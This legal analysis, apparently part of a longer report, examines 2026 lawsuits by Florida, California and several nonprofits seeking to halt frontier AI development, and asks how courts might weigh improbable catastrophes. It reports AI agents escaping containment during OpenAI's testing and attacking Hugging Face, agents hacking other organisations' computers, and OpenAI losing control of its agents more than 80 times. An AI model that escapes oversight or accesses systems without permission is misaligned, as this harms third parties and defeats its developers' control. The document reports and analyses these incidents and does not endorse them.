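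Under the voluntary cessation rule, a defendant usually cannot end a lawsuit just by stopping what it was doing, since it could start again once the case was dismissed. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), a case about mercury in a river, the US Supreme Court said the defendant must make it "absolutely clear" that the conduct could not reasonably be expected to happen again. OpenAI could not meet that standard because it had announced the conditions under which it planned to resume.

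That rule lets a case continue, but it does not entitle the plaintiff to an injunction. In *United States v. W.T. Grant Co.* (1953), the government sued a man who sat on the boards of competing companies, and he resigned. The Supreme Court held that his resignation did not make the case moot, but it upheld the trial judge's refusal to grant an injunction. The government had to show "some cognizable danger of recurrent violation", and the judge could consider how sincere the defendant was, how effectively he had stopped and the nature of his earlier violations. Florida's judges need not follow these federal decisions, but they would probably ask similar questions.

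The pause weakens Florida's case for an order before trial, because it is harder to show that harm from the next model is close while OpenAI is not training its most capable models. A judge might ask OpenAI to promise notice before it resumes training, and tell Florida to renew its motion then. But an order that only held OpenAI to its own pause would be little burden for as long as the company meant to continue the pause. If OpenAI resumed training before a hearing, the danger would be closer and the order would burden the company more.

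The pause in training does not stop a finished model from escaping during a test. The Hugging Face breach happened when OpenAI tested a model it had already trained, so Florida's proposed ban on new models might not have prevented it.

Florida's evidence code would generally bar Uthmeier from using the pause as an admission that OpenAI had been careless. A plaintiff cannot prove negligence in an earlier incident by showing that the defendant took precautions afterwards, because allowing such evidence would discourage people from taking precautions. Uthmeier could still use the pause to show that stopping is practical, if OpenAI claimed otherwise.

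### An undecided motion and the suits that followed

Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the case as under deliberation, with no hearing or ruling after the September motion. Walker and Lotz clarified in a correction to their article that Florida had asked for an ordinary temporary injunction, not an emergency one. That choice gave OpenAI time to respond, which is fair to a defendant facing such a sweeping order. But it is in tension with Florida's claim that only luck had prevented a disaster, and OpenAI could use it to argue that even the state did not think the danger was immediate.

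Even a Florida judge willing to grant the ban would have to consider how far the court's power extends. Uthmeier based the court's jurisdiction on OpenAI's sales to people in Florida. Those sales clearly allow the court to decide how OpenAI treats Florida's children, but they are a weaker basis for deciding what its engineers may train in California, especially if OpenAI never offers the resulting model in Florida.

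Other states filed eight suits on 14 October 2026, without waiting for a ruling on Florida's motion. Some of these suits sought limits on self-improving models, which help to develop their own successors. A state can ask for such limits without pleading nuisance, because consumer protection statutes like Florida's also authorise injunctions, but California relied on nuisance law as well in its November suit.

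## The nonprofits' suit to halt frontier AI at five companies (2026)

On 12 November 2026, about six weeks after Florida filed its motion against one company, four nonprofits sued five AI developers in San Francisco Superior Court (*Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic*). The nonprofits, which lack the attorney general's powers that Florida used, want a judge to stop all five companies from building anything more capable than what they already have. Their only claim is under a California statute on unfair business practices, through which they invoke public nuisance law.

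### The plaintiffs and the freeze they want

The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, the children's online safety group Heat Initiative, and the Alliance for Secure AI. One of their lawyers is Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, two OpenAI entities and two SpaceX entities.

The nonprofits want two orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would bar the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than the best they had on the day of the complaint. The other would bar them from using AI systems to autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable systems.

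If each company has its own ceiling, the leader keeps its lead and the others may not catch up. The ceiling also depends on whether "most capable" includes models a company has built but not released, which outsiders cannot inspect. A new model may be better than the old one at programming but worse at chemistry, so the parties would have to agree on what "more capable" means before anyone could obey the order.

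Florida would let OpenAI continue once a third party had approved its safeguards. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October would let it develop self-improving models if it could ensure they were aligned with human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits' ceiling has no such exception, although a California court can modify or lift an injunction if the facts change.

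Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond. As of 13 November, no defendant had filed an answer and no court had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic may point to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed on 29 September. The accord asks companies to commission outside safety checks and to track risks while they train and deploy models. But as EconoTimes notes, it has no mandatory timetable or penalties, so it does little to show that an injunction is unnecessary.

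### How a business statute brings in public nuisance

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". Violating almost any other law makes a business practice "unlawful", so a plaintiff can use the statute to enforce those other laws. In 1998 the California Supreme Court let a private plaintiff sue a supermarket chain under the statute for selling cigarettes to children, even though the criminal law against such sales gave private parties no right to sue.

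The nonprofits call five practices unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny:

- recursive self-improvement of AI systems;
- developing artificial general intelligence, which would match or exceed people at most intellectual tasks, or superintelligence, which would far surpass them;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack into other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

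The hacking is the only item on the nonprofits' list with an obvious law to borrow. California makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer, or cause someone to access it, without permission. A developer would reply that it did not know what its agents were doing. No California statute forbids building a superintelligence, so for most of the list the nonprofits must rely on public nuisance, which in California is both a misdemeanour and a ground for a civil suit.

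Section 3479 of California's Civil Code defines a nuisance broadly, to include anything that interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property because it is "injurious to health" or obstructs the free use of property. Under section 3480, a nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or "any considerable number of persons" at the same time. An AI system that cut off a city's water would easily fit both definitions. But section 3493 lets a private person sue over a public nuisance only if it is "specially injurious" to that person. A nonprofit suing over a threat to all of humanity would fail this special-injury rule.

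The nonprofits hope to avoid section 3493 by suing for unfair competition instead of nuisance. The companies have a serious objection based on *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), in which the California Supreme Court held that nobody can use the Unfair Competition Law to bring a suit that another statute actually bars. The words "but not otherwise" in section 3493 look like such a bar. The nonprofits can answer that section 3493 limits only suits for nuisance, and that the Unfair Competition Law has its own rule about who may sue. The cigarette case supports them, but the law in that case simply did not mention private suits.

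The complaint also relies on the ban on "unfair" practices (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*). Some California courts decide whether a practice is unfair by weighing its usefulness against the gravity of the harm. Under that test, the plaintiffs need not show that the practice breaks another law, but a single trial judge would have to decide whether the benefits of more capable AI are worth the danger. California judges may decline claims that would make them settle complex economic policy, as a state appeals court did in 2001 in a dispute over how a health plan passed financial risk to a doctors' organisation.

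### An existing nuisance and a threatened one

The nonprofits plead both existing and threatened nuisance. According to Claims Journal, they accuse the companies of practices that create a public nuisance, and point to both past incidents and possible future harm. In the complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other nonprofits allege that frontier systems are "already autonomously breaking the law and causing harm" and are now the least capable they will ever be.

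The existing nuisance is easier to prove, because AI agents have already broken into other organisations' computers, but it does not justify the freeze. Like Florida's proposed ban, the ceiling would leave OpenAI free to keep testing the models that attacked Hugging Face. An order to contain those models properly would deal with the existing nuisance much better. To stop more capable models, the nonprofits have to prove the threatened nuisance.

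Section 3479 does not specify how likely a threatened nuisance must be, so California judges apply their general rules on injunctions, which are fairly strict. In *East Bay Municipal Utility District v. Department of Forestry* (1996), a dispute over logging upstream of a utility's reservoirs, a state appeals court said that the injury must be "impending" and "so immediately likely" that only an injunction can avoid it. Another appeals court said in 2000 that a judge cannot grant an injunction because of a plaintiff's fears alone, and needs evidence of a "realistic prospect" that the defendant intends to commit the prohibited act.

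California has also rejected Commissioner Roy's theory that danger is itself a nuisance, at least for private nuisance. In *Koll-Irvine Center Property Owners Association v. County of Orange* (1994), owners of property beside an airport feared that its jet fuel tanks would explode. A state appeals court held that they could not sue for private nuisance when the only interference with their use of the land was fear of a future injury. Their public nuisance claim failed because they had no special injury. The nonprofits would have to persuade a judge that a catastrophe is coming, because showing that people reasonably fear one would not be enough.

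The Unfair Competition Law lets a court enjoin anyone who "proposes to engage" in unfair competition, so the nonprofits do not have to wait until a company starts training its next model. The companies openly propose to build more capable models, but building one is unlawful only if it breaks another law. If that law is public nuisance, the judge must still consider how likely the harm is.

The nonprofits have one encouraging precedent from California. In the nineteenth century, mining companies there used powerful jets of water to wash gold out of hillsides, and the debris filled riverbeds and flooded farms downstream. In *People v. Gold Run Ditch & Mining Co.* (1884), the attorney general sued one of these companies, which argued that many other miners were doing the same thing. The California Supreme Court upheld an injunction anyway, because a court can stop everyone who contributes to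 a nuisance, together or one at a time. It also wrote that a legitimate business can grow until it threatens "the safety of the people". The ruling handles the problem of several polluters sharing a river better than Holmes did, and it makes it harder for an AI company to defend itself by pointing to its competitors. However, the debris had been burying farmland for years, so nobody had to predict the harm it would do.

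### Standing through money spent

In 2004 California's voters limited standing in private suits under the Unfair Competition Law to people who have "lost money or property" because of the challenged practice. A nonprofit that has only spent money opposing the practice may not qualify.

*California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) made this much easier. Aetna, a health insurer, had a policy of discouraging its doctors from referring patients to doctors outside its network. The association's staff spent 200 to 250 hours responding, including by advising doctors and writing to regulators. The California Supreme Court held that this was enough for standing. An organisation has standing if an unfair practice threatens a genuine mission that it already had and it spends resources responding, not counting those spent on the lawsuit or preparing for it.

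EconoTimes reports that Irreplaceable claims to have moved resources from other work to the risks of AI. That allegation closely follows *Aetna*, and it may explain why Irreplaceable is the first plaintiff named. A group that exists to campaign about AI would find it harder to show that the companies made it divert money from other work. But the companies can ask which practice caused the spending. If Irreplaceable was responding to break-ins by existing agents, it has a stake in stopping break-ins, but a judge might doubt that it has a stake in stopping models that do not exist yet.

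The companies may also ask California's courts to reconsider *Aetna*. In the 2024 case about mifepristone, the US Supreme Court said that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by campaigning against the defendant. That decision binds only federal courts, but the companies can argue that California's rule should become stricter when the federal one does, because the state's voters declared in 2004 that they wanted to prevent suits by lawyers whose clients had no injury under the federal Constitution.

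If one of the nonprofits has standing, it can seek an order that protects everybody. In *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), the California Supreme Court confirmed that a single plaintiff may seek an injunction for the benefit of the general public without bringing a class action. Hunt, who sued OpenAI in federal court, could not show that his general concern gave him a personal stake, but in California a nonprofit might have standing because it spent a few hundred hours of staff time.

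### State court and no damages

The nonprofits' suit is also likely to stay in state court. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all have their headquarters in California, and under federal law, a defendant sued in its home state cannot move a case to federal court merely because the parties are from different states. The companies would need a question of federal law to move the case. OpenAI needed one in Florida too, and a federal judge sent that case back to state court.

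The San Francisco court also has a clearer basis than Florida's for telling those four companies what they may do in California.

Private plaintiffs cannot get damages under the Unfair Competition Law, only an injunction and the return of money or property the defendant took from them. That suits plaintiffs who want to prevent harm. They need not show that an AI system harmed a particular person or put a dollar value on the harm, and a judge decides the case without a jury. But, as in the hog cases, a judge who cannot award damages instead of an injunction may be reluctant to rule for them at all.

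The nonprofits also have to connect the companies to the harm. In the *Firearm Cases* (2005), California cities and counties sued gun makers and distributors for public nuisance and unfair competition. A state appeals court rejected both claims because the plaintiffs had no evidence linking the companies' sales practices to guns that criminals obtained. The decision is a real obstacle to the nonprofits' claims about biological weapons, because they fear that AI will help other people make the weapons, and those people would be the ones committing the crime. It matters less when a company's own AI agents escape during its tests.

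### What the executives' warnings prove

The nonprofits rely heavily on the defendants' own words. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was about a 25 per cent chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". That figure is far higher than any a judge in the collider dispute had to consider. Like the warnings Florida quoted, Amodei's statement goes against the speaker's commercial interest.

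But Amodei's phrase "really, really badly" could cover extinction, dictatorship or a long economic disaster, and only some of those would be a nuisance. He was talking about AI in general, not Anthropic's next model, and gave no date. If the 25 per cent risk were spread over 20 years, with the same risk each year, it would be about 1.4 per cent a year, or about 0.3 per cent for each of five companies contributing equally. That would not satisfy a California judge who required injury to be "so immediately likely" that only an order could avoid it.

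The figure also doesn't show how much an injunction would reduce the risk. If halting these five companies would lower the risk from 25 per cent to 20 per cent, the injunction's benefit would be five percentage points. If less careful developers abroad took the lead, the risk might rise. Amodei co-founded Anthropic, which builds the technology he warns about, so he presumably doubts that people would be safer if it alone stopped.

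Sam Altman's remark is more alarming but less useful. In 2015 he said that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that "there will be great companies created" in the meantime. Taken literally, this puts the chance above half, which no other statement in the complaint's opening pages does. But it sounds like a joke, and Altman made it before OpenAI existed. Under California's evidence rules, a plaintiff can use a statement against a company if the company had authorised the speaker to make it, which OpenAI could not yet have done. The nonprofits might do better to question Altman under oath about what he believes now.

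Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, compared AI development to "summoning the demon" in 2014, long before SpaceX had an AI business. In 2023 he said that AI could cause "civilization destruction". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has acknowledged concerns about keeping superintelligence under human control. None of these statements includes an estimate. A Google DeepMind paper is more helpful to the nonprofits because it says that AI matching human intelligence could plausibly arrive by 2030 and could do harm that might "permanently destroy humanity". But the paper also proposes ways to prevent that harm, so Google would use it to show that it takes safety seriously.

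At trial, an expert who adopted Amodei's figure of 25 per cent would have to explain its basis, because the California Supreme Court told trial judges in *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012) to exclude expert opinions that rest on speculation. Nobody has a measurement to support the figure comparable to the surveyor's measurement of the soil slipping towards Hooper's farmhouse in Cornwall.

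Anthropic's statement to investors is the best evidence of the group, though not of how likely a catastrophe is. On 10 November, two days before the suit, Anthropic amended the US government filing for its public share offering. It warned that a catastrophic AI incident could do so much harm that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it. Companies have to disclose the main risks to buyers of their shares, and their lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of, so the warning does not show that Anthropic thinks such an incident is likely. It does help to show that damages would be inadequate, because people who had to wait and sue afterwards would have nothing to collect if neither Anthropic nor its insurers could pay.

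The nonprofits could also quote the executives' warnings to show that the companies knew of the danger. Such knowledge mattered in *People v. ConAgra* (2017), where a California appeals court largely upheld an order that three companies pay to remove lead paint from old houses. The companies there were liable because they had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing that it was dangerous. But scientists had established that lead poisons children, and the paint was already on the walls, whereas the nonprofits' suit concerns threatened harm.

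Hetzscholdt thinks the nonprofits have better evidence of danger than of their right to this injunction. He criticises them for assuming that developers who don't fully understand their models can't control them. He points out that nobody can fully predict how aircraft or medicines will behave either, yet people manage the risks. The criticism is fair, but the comparison also helps the nonprofits, because regulators have to approve aircraft and medicines before companies can sell them.

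### The attorney general's narrower case

Four days after the nonprofits sued, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court. He also relies on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance. He doesn't have to show a special injury or lost money, because the legislature lets him enforce both laws for the public. He can also seek civil penalties.

The nonprofits allege that no reliable method exists for controlling frontier systems, whereas Bonta, the Attorney General of California, wants AI companies to go on developing them with adequate safeguards. In his complaint, he dismisses "science fiction fantasies" about rogue machines and calls the Hugging Face attack foreseeable, because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Judges in the gunpowder cases divided in much the same way over whether stored powder was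 a nuisance only when it was kept carelessly or even when it was kept with care.

Bonta's case is easier to prove, and it could hurt the nonprofits. If a judge orders OpenAI to isolate its test environments and monitor its agents, the companies can argue that nobody has shown that a freeze is also necessary. But the nonprofits can use some of Bonta's evidence. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is strong evidence that it is likely to lose control again, though the number alone does not show how serious the incidents were. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. If a state with subpoena powers got no more than that, the nonprofits will badly need to survive a motion to dismiss so that they can get discovery.

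In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), California Attorney General Bonta's office argues that people should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". Holmes had told St. Louis to filter its water whatever Chicago did. That advice was sensible when one filter could deal with everyone's sewage, but it is harder to expect every hospital and library to defend its computers against hundreds of agents working together.

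### The suit over an agreement to slow down

In September 2026, AI users in Florida and California had sued for the opposite reason. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that they argue a collective slowdown could harm paying subscribers.

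Good intentions may not protect the companies. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The US Supreme Court refused to consider whether they were right, because Congress had decided in favour of competition. The AI companies could reply that they agreed on precautions, not on prices or customers. The outcome would depend on what they promised one another.

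The nonprofits argue that competition pushes each company towards more capable AI. A company can lawfully pause alone, but it may lose customers to its rivals. If the companies agree to pause together, their customers may sue. A court order against all five would remove much of this difficulty, although developers outside the case could keep developing more capable AI.

The companies would have to be careful about how such an order came about. If they settled with the nonprofits by promising one another to stop at the same level, subscribers could challenge that promise too. They would make no such promise by obeying an order they had fought in court.

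## How courts could weigh a small chance against an enormous harm

The states and nonprofits suing over frontier AI can show that AI agents will probably break into more computers, but have much less evidence that a catastrophe is likely. Under the rules most American courts state, a claim based on the catastrophe alone would fail, however many people it might kill. Some legal scholars want courts to accept a lower probability when the threatened harm is greater. This idea can be written as a one-line formula, which gives sensible answers in some cases and absurd ones in others.

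### The proposals of Sharp, Doane and Smith

Andrew Sharp's *An Ounce of Prevention* (1988) urged courts to rehabilitate the doctrine of anticipatory nuisance, which prevents very little if plaintiffs must first show that harm is nearly certain. Sharp wanted judges to consider the gravity of a threat along with its probability. Charles Doane's *Beyond Fear* (1990) proposed a doctrine for injunctions against improbable catastrophes. Courts usually respond to such claims by saying that fear alone is not enough. Doane agreed, but he would not have let a low probability alone defeat a claim.

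George Smith (2005), in *Re-Validating The Doctrine of Anticipatory Nuisance*, blamed the doctrine's neglect on the burden of proof, which legislatures and courts usually set at "reasonable certainty" or "high probability". He wanted judges to include both the probability and the magnitude of the injury in the balancing they already do, and legislatures to specify what evidence meets a standard such as reasonable certainty of harm.

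The majority in *Wilsonville*, the Illinois landfill case, required the injury to be highly probable. The three scholars would lower that requirement when the harm is grave, much as section 933 of the Restatement suggests. Smith's proposal for legislation could work against their approach, because a statute that spells out how to prove reasonable certainty still shuts out anyone who fears an improbable disaster. A judge who weighs probability against magnitude also needs to know how much greater the harm must be to make up for a lower probability.

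### The expected-harm comparison

Judge Learned Hand gave negligence law a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. Under it, a person is careless if they fail to take a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the injury it would cause (L). In *Courting Disaster*, a study of how judges handle climate lawsuits, Weaver and Kysar (2017) note that a Dutch court used the same three factors to decide what its government owed the public.

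Hand's formula needs one change before a judge can use it for injunctions. P is the whole probability of the accident, which is the right number only if the precaution would remove the danger completely. An injunction seldom does. The comparison should therefore be:

**Grant the order if Δp × H > C**

Here Δp is how much the order would reduce the probability of the harm, H is the size of the harm, and C is the cost of the order to everyone, including the defendant's customers.

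If an activity could cause several kinds of harm, the judge calculates Δp × H for each and adds the results. A federal appeals court reasoned along these lines in the 1964 *Kinsman Transit* case, about a drifting ship that led to a flood in Buffalo. If someone's conduct carried a large risk of small damage, the court saw no reason to excuse them from paying for greater damage of the same sort just because the greater damage was unlikely. But the case was a suit for damages after the flood, not a request for an injunction to prevent one.

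Judge Richard Posner proposed a different formula for preliminary injunctions in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). He would grant one if P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd, where P is the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial, Hp is the harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses the order, and Hd is the harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it. A dissenting judge predicted that lawyers would dress up their arguments in numbers. Because P is the chance that the plaintiff wins, not the chance that the harm occurs, a judge facing an improbable catastrophe would still need the expected-harm comparison to work out Hp.

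### A worked example: the gunpowder store

The numbers in this example and the next are invented. Suppose a powder store near a row of houses has a 1 in 500 chance of exploding each year, and an explosion would kill 20 people. At $10 million a life, roughly what American regulators use when they value small reductions in the risk of death, the harm would be $200 million.

The neighbours ask a judge to make the owner move the powder to a remote ravine, where the chance of an explosion that hurts anyone would be 1 in 5,000 a year. The order would reduce the risk by 9 in 5,000, which is worth $360,000 a year. Carting the powder further would cost $100,000 a year, so the judge should grant the order.

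If no ravine were available, and shopkeepers responded to the order by hiding kegs in their cellars, as Justice Livingston feared in *People v. Sands*, the chance of an equally deadly explosion somewhere in town might fall by only 1 in 10,000. That reduction would be worth $20,000 a year. If the order still cost $100,000, the judge should refuse it, even though the store would be just as dangerous as before.

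### A worked example: a six-month pause

Suppose next that a developer is about to release a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills 10 million people. At $10 million a life, the harm is $100 trillion. A plaintiff asks for a six-month pause, which would cost the developer and its customers $4 billion. The order would be justified if it cut the probability of disaster by at least 1 in 25,000 (the cost divided by the harm).

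If the developer used the six months to repair a known weakness in its containment, and the repair halved the risk, the pause would reduce the risk by 1 in 20,000. That reduction is worth $5 billion, so the pause would only just be worth its cost. If rivals released equally dangerous models in the meantime, the pause might reduce the risk by only 1 in a million, which is worth $100 million, far less than the pause would cost.

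A higher total risk does not change this second answer. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 100, and the pause still reduced it by only 1 in a million, the order would be worth the same $100 million. A court therefore needs evidence of how much the order would reduce the risk, even when the estimated total risk is frightening.

### The same numbers under the usual tests

A "more likely than not" test is met if the chance of harm exceeds 50 per cent. The table applies this test to the invented cases and to one in which a model would probably do $1 billion of damage and an order costing $4 billion would reduce the chance of that damage by ten percentage points.

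| Invented case | Chance of harm without the order | Reduction | Value of the reduction | Cost of the order | Expected-harm comparison | More likely than not? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powder moved to a ravine | 1 in 500 a year | 9 in 5,000 | $360,000 | $100,000 | Grant | No |
| Powder hidden in cellars | 1 in 500 a year | 1 in 10,000 | $20,000 | $100,000 | Refuse | No |
| Pause used to repair containment | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | $5 billion | $4 billion | Grant | No |
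| Pause while rivals continue | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | $100 million | $4 billion | Refuse | No |
| Greater danger, rivals continue | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | $100 million | $4 billion | Refuse | No |
| Probable but smaller damage | 60% | 10 points | $100 million | $4 billion | Refuse | Yes |

All six cases fail the "necessarily result" test, which requires near certainty. Tennessee's Supreme Court applied a test of that kind to a planned crematory. According to LexPlug's *State Ex Rel. Cunningham v. Feezell*, the court refused an injunction because the allegations did not show that the crematory would cause "certain injury" in a thinly populated rural area.

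The powder store would have to stand for nearly 350 years before an explosion became more likely than not. Even a one in three chance of killing 10 million people would fail the more-likely-than-not test. But the plaintiff in the last case passes it, although the order would cost forty times what it is worth, and the judge would have to rely on the balance of hardships to refuse.

A court could keep the ordinary civil standard of proof and apply it to the size of the risk. The plaintiff would have to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that the pause would reduce the chance of disaster by at least 1 in 25,000. This would change the law less than it sounds, but it can give the wrong answer when experts disagree. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the model is harmless and a 40 per cent chance that it carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of disaster. The average risk is 1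 in 2,500, and halving it would be worth $20 billion. Yet a judge who must decide which view is more likely to be right would find the model harmless and refuse the order.

### The Asian carp case

One federal appeals court refused an injunction largely because the order would have added little. Five states feared that two species of Asian carp would swim into Lake Michigan through the same Chicago canal that Missouri had complained about, and ruin fisheries worth billions of dollars. They sued the US Army Corps of Engineers and Chicago's water authority, which run the waterway, and asked for a preliminary injunction requiring more physical barriers.

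The trial judge refused to issue an interim order. In *State of Michigan v. United States Army Corps of Engineers*, Judge Diane Wood (2011) wrote for the appeals court that the trial judge had underestimated the states' case. She saw a "good or perhaps even a substantial likelihood of harm" and had little doubt that an invasion would be irreparable. But she upheld the refusal because state and federal agencies were already working hard to stop the fish, partly with electric barriers in the canal, and she thought an interim order "would only get in the way". In the formula, p and H were both large, but Δp was close to zero.

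An AI developer with a large safety team would want to rely on this reasoning, but the defendants in the carp case were public bodies that were working with many other agencies and had no product to sell. A court has less reason to assume that a company racing its competitors will do all it should. Wood also said the court could reconsider if the agencies reduced their efforts or new information emerged.

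Wood's account of the legal test helps plaintiffs more than the result does. She saw no meaningful difference between a threat that is "imminent", "significant", "real" or an "unreasonable risk". In her view, a judge should ask whether the nuisance is close enough that an order is needed to prevent it. She also cited a 1919 treatise by John Norton Pomeroy, under which a mere possibility is not enough but a court may act if "the risk of its happening is greater than a reasonable man would incur". A reasonable person accepts a 1 in 100 chance of a wet coat but not of a fatal crash, so Pomeroy's test lets a court consider the size of the harm. But Wood was applying federal common law, and state courts do not have to follow her.

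### Thin stories of extinction

A plaintiff who wants to win under the formula can always claim a bigger harm. If everyone on Earth would die, H is about $80 quadrillion at $10 million a life, and a $4 billion pause is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by 1 in 20 million. If H also counts ten quadrillion people who might otherwise live in the future, a reduction of 1 in 25 trillion is enough. No expert could convince a judge that a risk is smaller than that, so anyone with a story about extinction could stop almost any project.

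Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger promises an astronomical reward to a victim who hands over his wallet. The victim doubts the promise, but the mugger can always promise a reward large enough to outweigh the doubt. Weaver and Kysar mention Cass Sunstein's proposal for an "extermination premium", which would count the death of a whole population as worse than the sum of the individual deaths. There may be good moral reasons for such a premium, but it would make the problem worse by giving more weight to poorly supported claims of catastrophe.

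The developer could make the same kind of argument, saying that the paused model could have found a way to stop a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone. The judge would then have to compare two enormous numbers, neither supported by evidence.

The best reply is to require a minimum of credible evidence before the weighing begins. American environmental law has faced a similar problem. *Thinking About the "Practically Unthinkable"*, an article in the Federalist Society's review, points out that the National Environmental Policy Act leaves it very unclear which improbable risks an agency must study. A 1986 regulation under the act required agencies to consider unlikely catastrophes if there was "credible scientific evidence" for them and not just "pure conjecture". The government withdrew that regulation in 2025, along with the rest of that set of rules. The German court in the collider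 dispute and the judges in *Ethyl* also required more than a bare possibility.

Such a minimum should depend on the quality of the evidence, because a fixed cut-off, such as 1 in 10,000, would encourage experts to put their estimates just above or just below it. Evidence is scarcest for disasters that have never happened, so courts applying this rule will sometimes reject claims that should have succeeded. Without a minimum, however, courts using the formula could not distinguish serious dangers from invented ones.

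A court could also limit whose lives it counts. A state attorney general sues on behalf of the state's current residents, and Florida has about 23 million. If a Florida judge counted only their lives, a disaster that killed them all would be a harm of $230 trillion. The $4 billion pause would then be justified only if it reduced the probability of that disaster by at least 1 in 57,500, and plaintiffs would need more than a story to show that.

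### Probabilities a judge cannot check

Even with credible evidence, a judge may be unable to tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000, especially when the risk comes from an AI model with no track record.

One answer is to discount fragile estimates. Suppose the plaintiff's expert puts the risk at 1 in 1,000, but the judge thinks the expert's reasoning has only a 10 per cent chance of being sound and that the risk is otherwise 1 in a million. The combined risk is then about 1 in 10,000, the figure in the example, and a pause that halved it would just be worthwhile. If the judge put the chance that the reasoning is sound at 1 per cent, the combined risk would be about 1 in 91,000 and the same pause would be far too expensive. The pause becomes worthwhile when that chance is about 8 per cent, and few judges could say whether a witness's reasoning has a 5 per cent or a 10 per cent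 chance of being sound.

A fragile estimate can also be too low. Weaver and Kysar warn that people tend to confuse uncertainty with low probability. Their example is a dam of coal waste at Buffalo Creek, West Virginia, which collapsed in 1972 and killed 125 people. Officials had looked at earlier collapses, which did fairly minor property damage, and ignored the possibility of anything worse. A judge who lowers every alarming estimate to bring it closer to the historical record would repeat their mistake. An error in a developer's proof of safety could also hide a risk.

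Wood's treatment of the carp evidence is a better model. Scientists had found carp DNA in the water beyond the electric barriers. The DNA might have come from dead or distant fish, and it did not show how many live carp were present. Netting and poisoning had turned up few signs of carp. But DNA tests can detect fish that nets miss, so she concluded that the evidence was "worth something". She gave it limited weight without treating the chance of an invasion as zero.

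Judges can also work backwards, as Posner suggested in *Catastrophe* (2004). They can first work out how large a reduction in risk would justify the order, and then ask whether the evidence plausibly supports one that large. In the example, they would not need to know whether the pause reduces the risk by 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 5,000, because either is well above the threshold of 1 in 25,000. This works when the evidence clearly puts the reduction above or below the threshold. When it does not, the plaintiff should lose, because the plaintiff has the burden of proof.

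### What a mistaken order would cost

A mistaken order can kill people too. In the example, the pause was worth $5 billion and cost $4 billion. If it also delayed a medical discovery and 100 more people died as a result, the cost would rise by $1 billion and the pause would no longer be worth ordering. A developer could easily find an expert to say that having a better model six months sooner would save more than 100 lives.

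That evidence needs the same scrutiny as the plaintiff's. A developer who says that its next model will cure diseases should have to explain how, and why existing models could not do the same work. A pause postpones most benefits without destroying them, so the judge should count only the lives that would be lost because a treatment arrived too late. The judge should count those deaths even though nobody can name the victims in advance.

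A court can reduce the cost of a mistake by making the order easy to revise. Suppose the judge orders tests to be finished within two months and will lift the pause if the model passes. Two months cost a third of $4 billion, or about $1.3 billion. If there is a 75 per cent chance that the model passes, the average cost of the order falls from $4 billion to $2 billion, and the order needs to reduce the risk by only 1 in 50,000 to justify that cost. Revising the order later helps only if the mistake was granting the pause, because nobody can undo a disaster that the pause would have prevented.

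This argument depends on reliable tests, though. A test that wrongly cleared the model would remove the protection, and one that no model could pass would turn a temporary order into a permanent one. Judges are also tempted to grant weak claims when a mistaken order can be revised later.

### How judges have treated catastrophic claims about the climate

Under the formula, a larger harm helps the plaintiff, but in American courts it has often hurt the plaintiff instead. Weaver and Kysar reported in 2017 that federal judges had disposed of all four major suits over damage from climate change without deciding whether the defendants had committed a legal wrong.

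In *Kivalina*, an Alaskan village of about 400 people sued 24 energy companies for the cost of moving away from the rising sea. The trial judge held that the village lacked standing. In *American Electric Power*, eight states and New York City asked for limits on power companies' emissions. The trial judge thought the size of the order they wanted showed the "transcendently legislative nature" of the case. The US Supreme Court ruled against them in 2011 on the narrower ground that Congress, through the Clean Air Act, had given the Environmental Protection Agency the job of regulating those emissions.

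In *Comer*, Mississippi landowners blamed fossil fuel companies for making Hurricane Katrina worse, and a panel of three appeals judges let part of the case proceed. The full court voted to rehear it, which automatically cancelled the panel's ruling. Then another judge withdrew, leaving too few to decide the case. The court dismissed the appeal, so the trial judge's dismissal stood.

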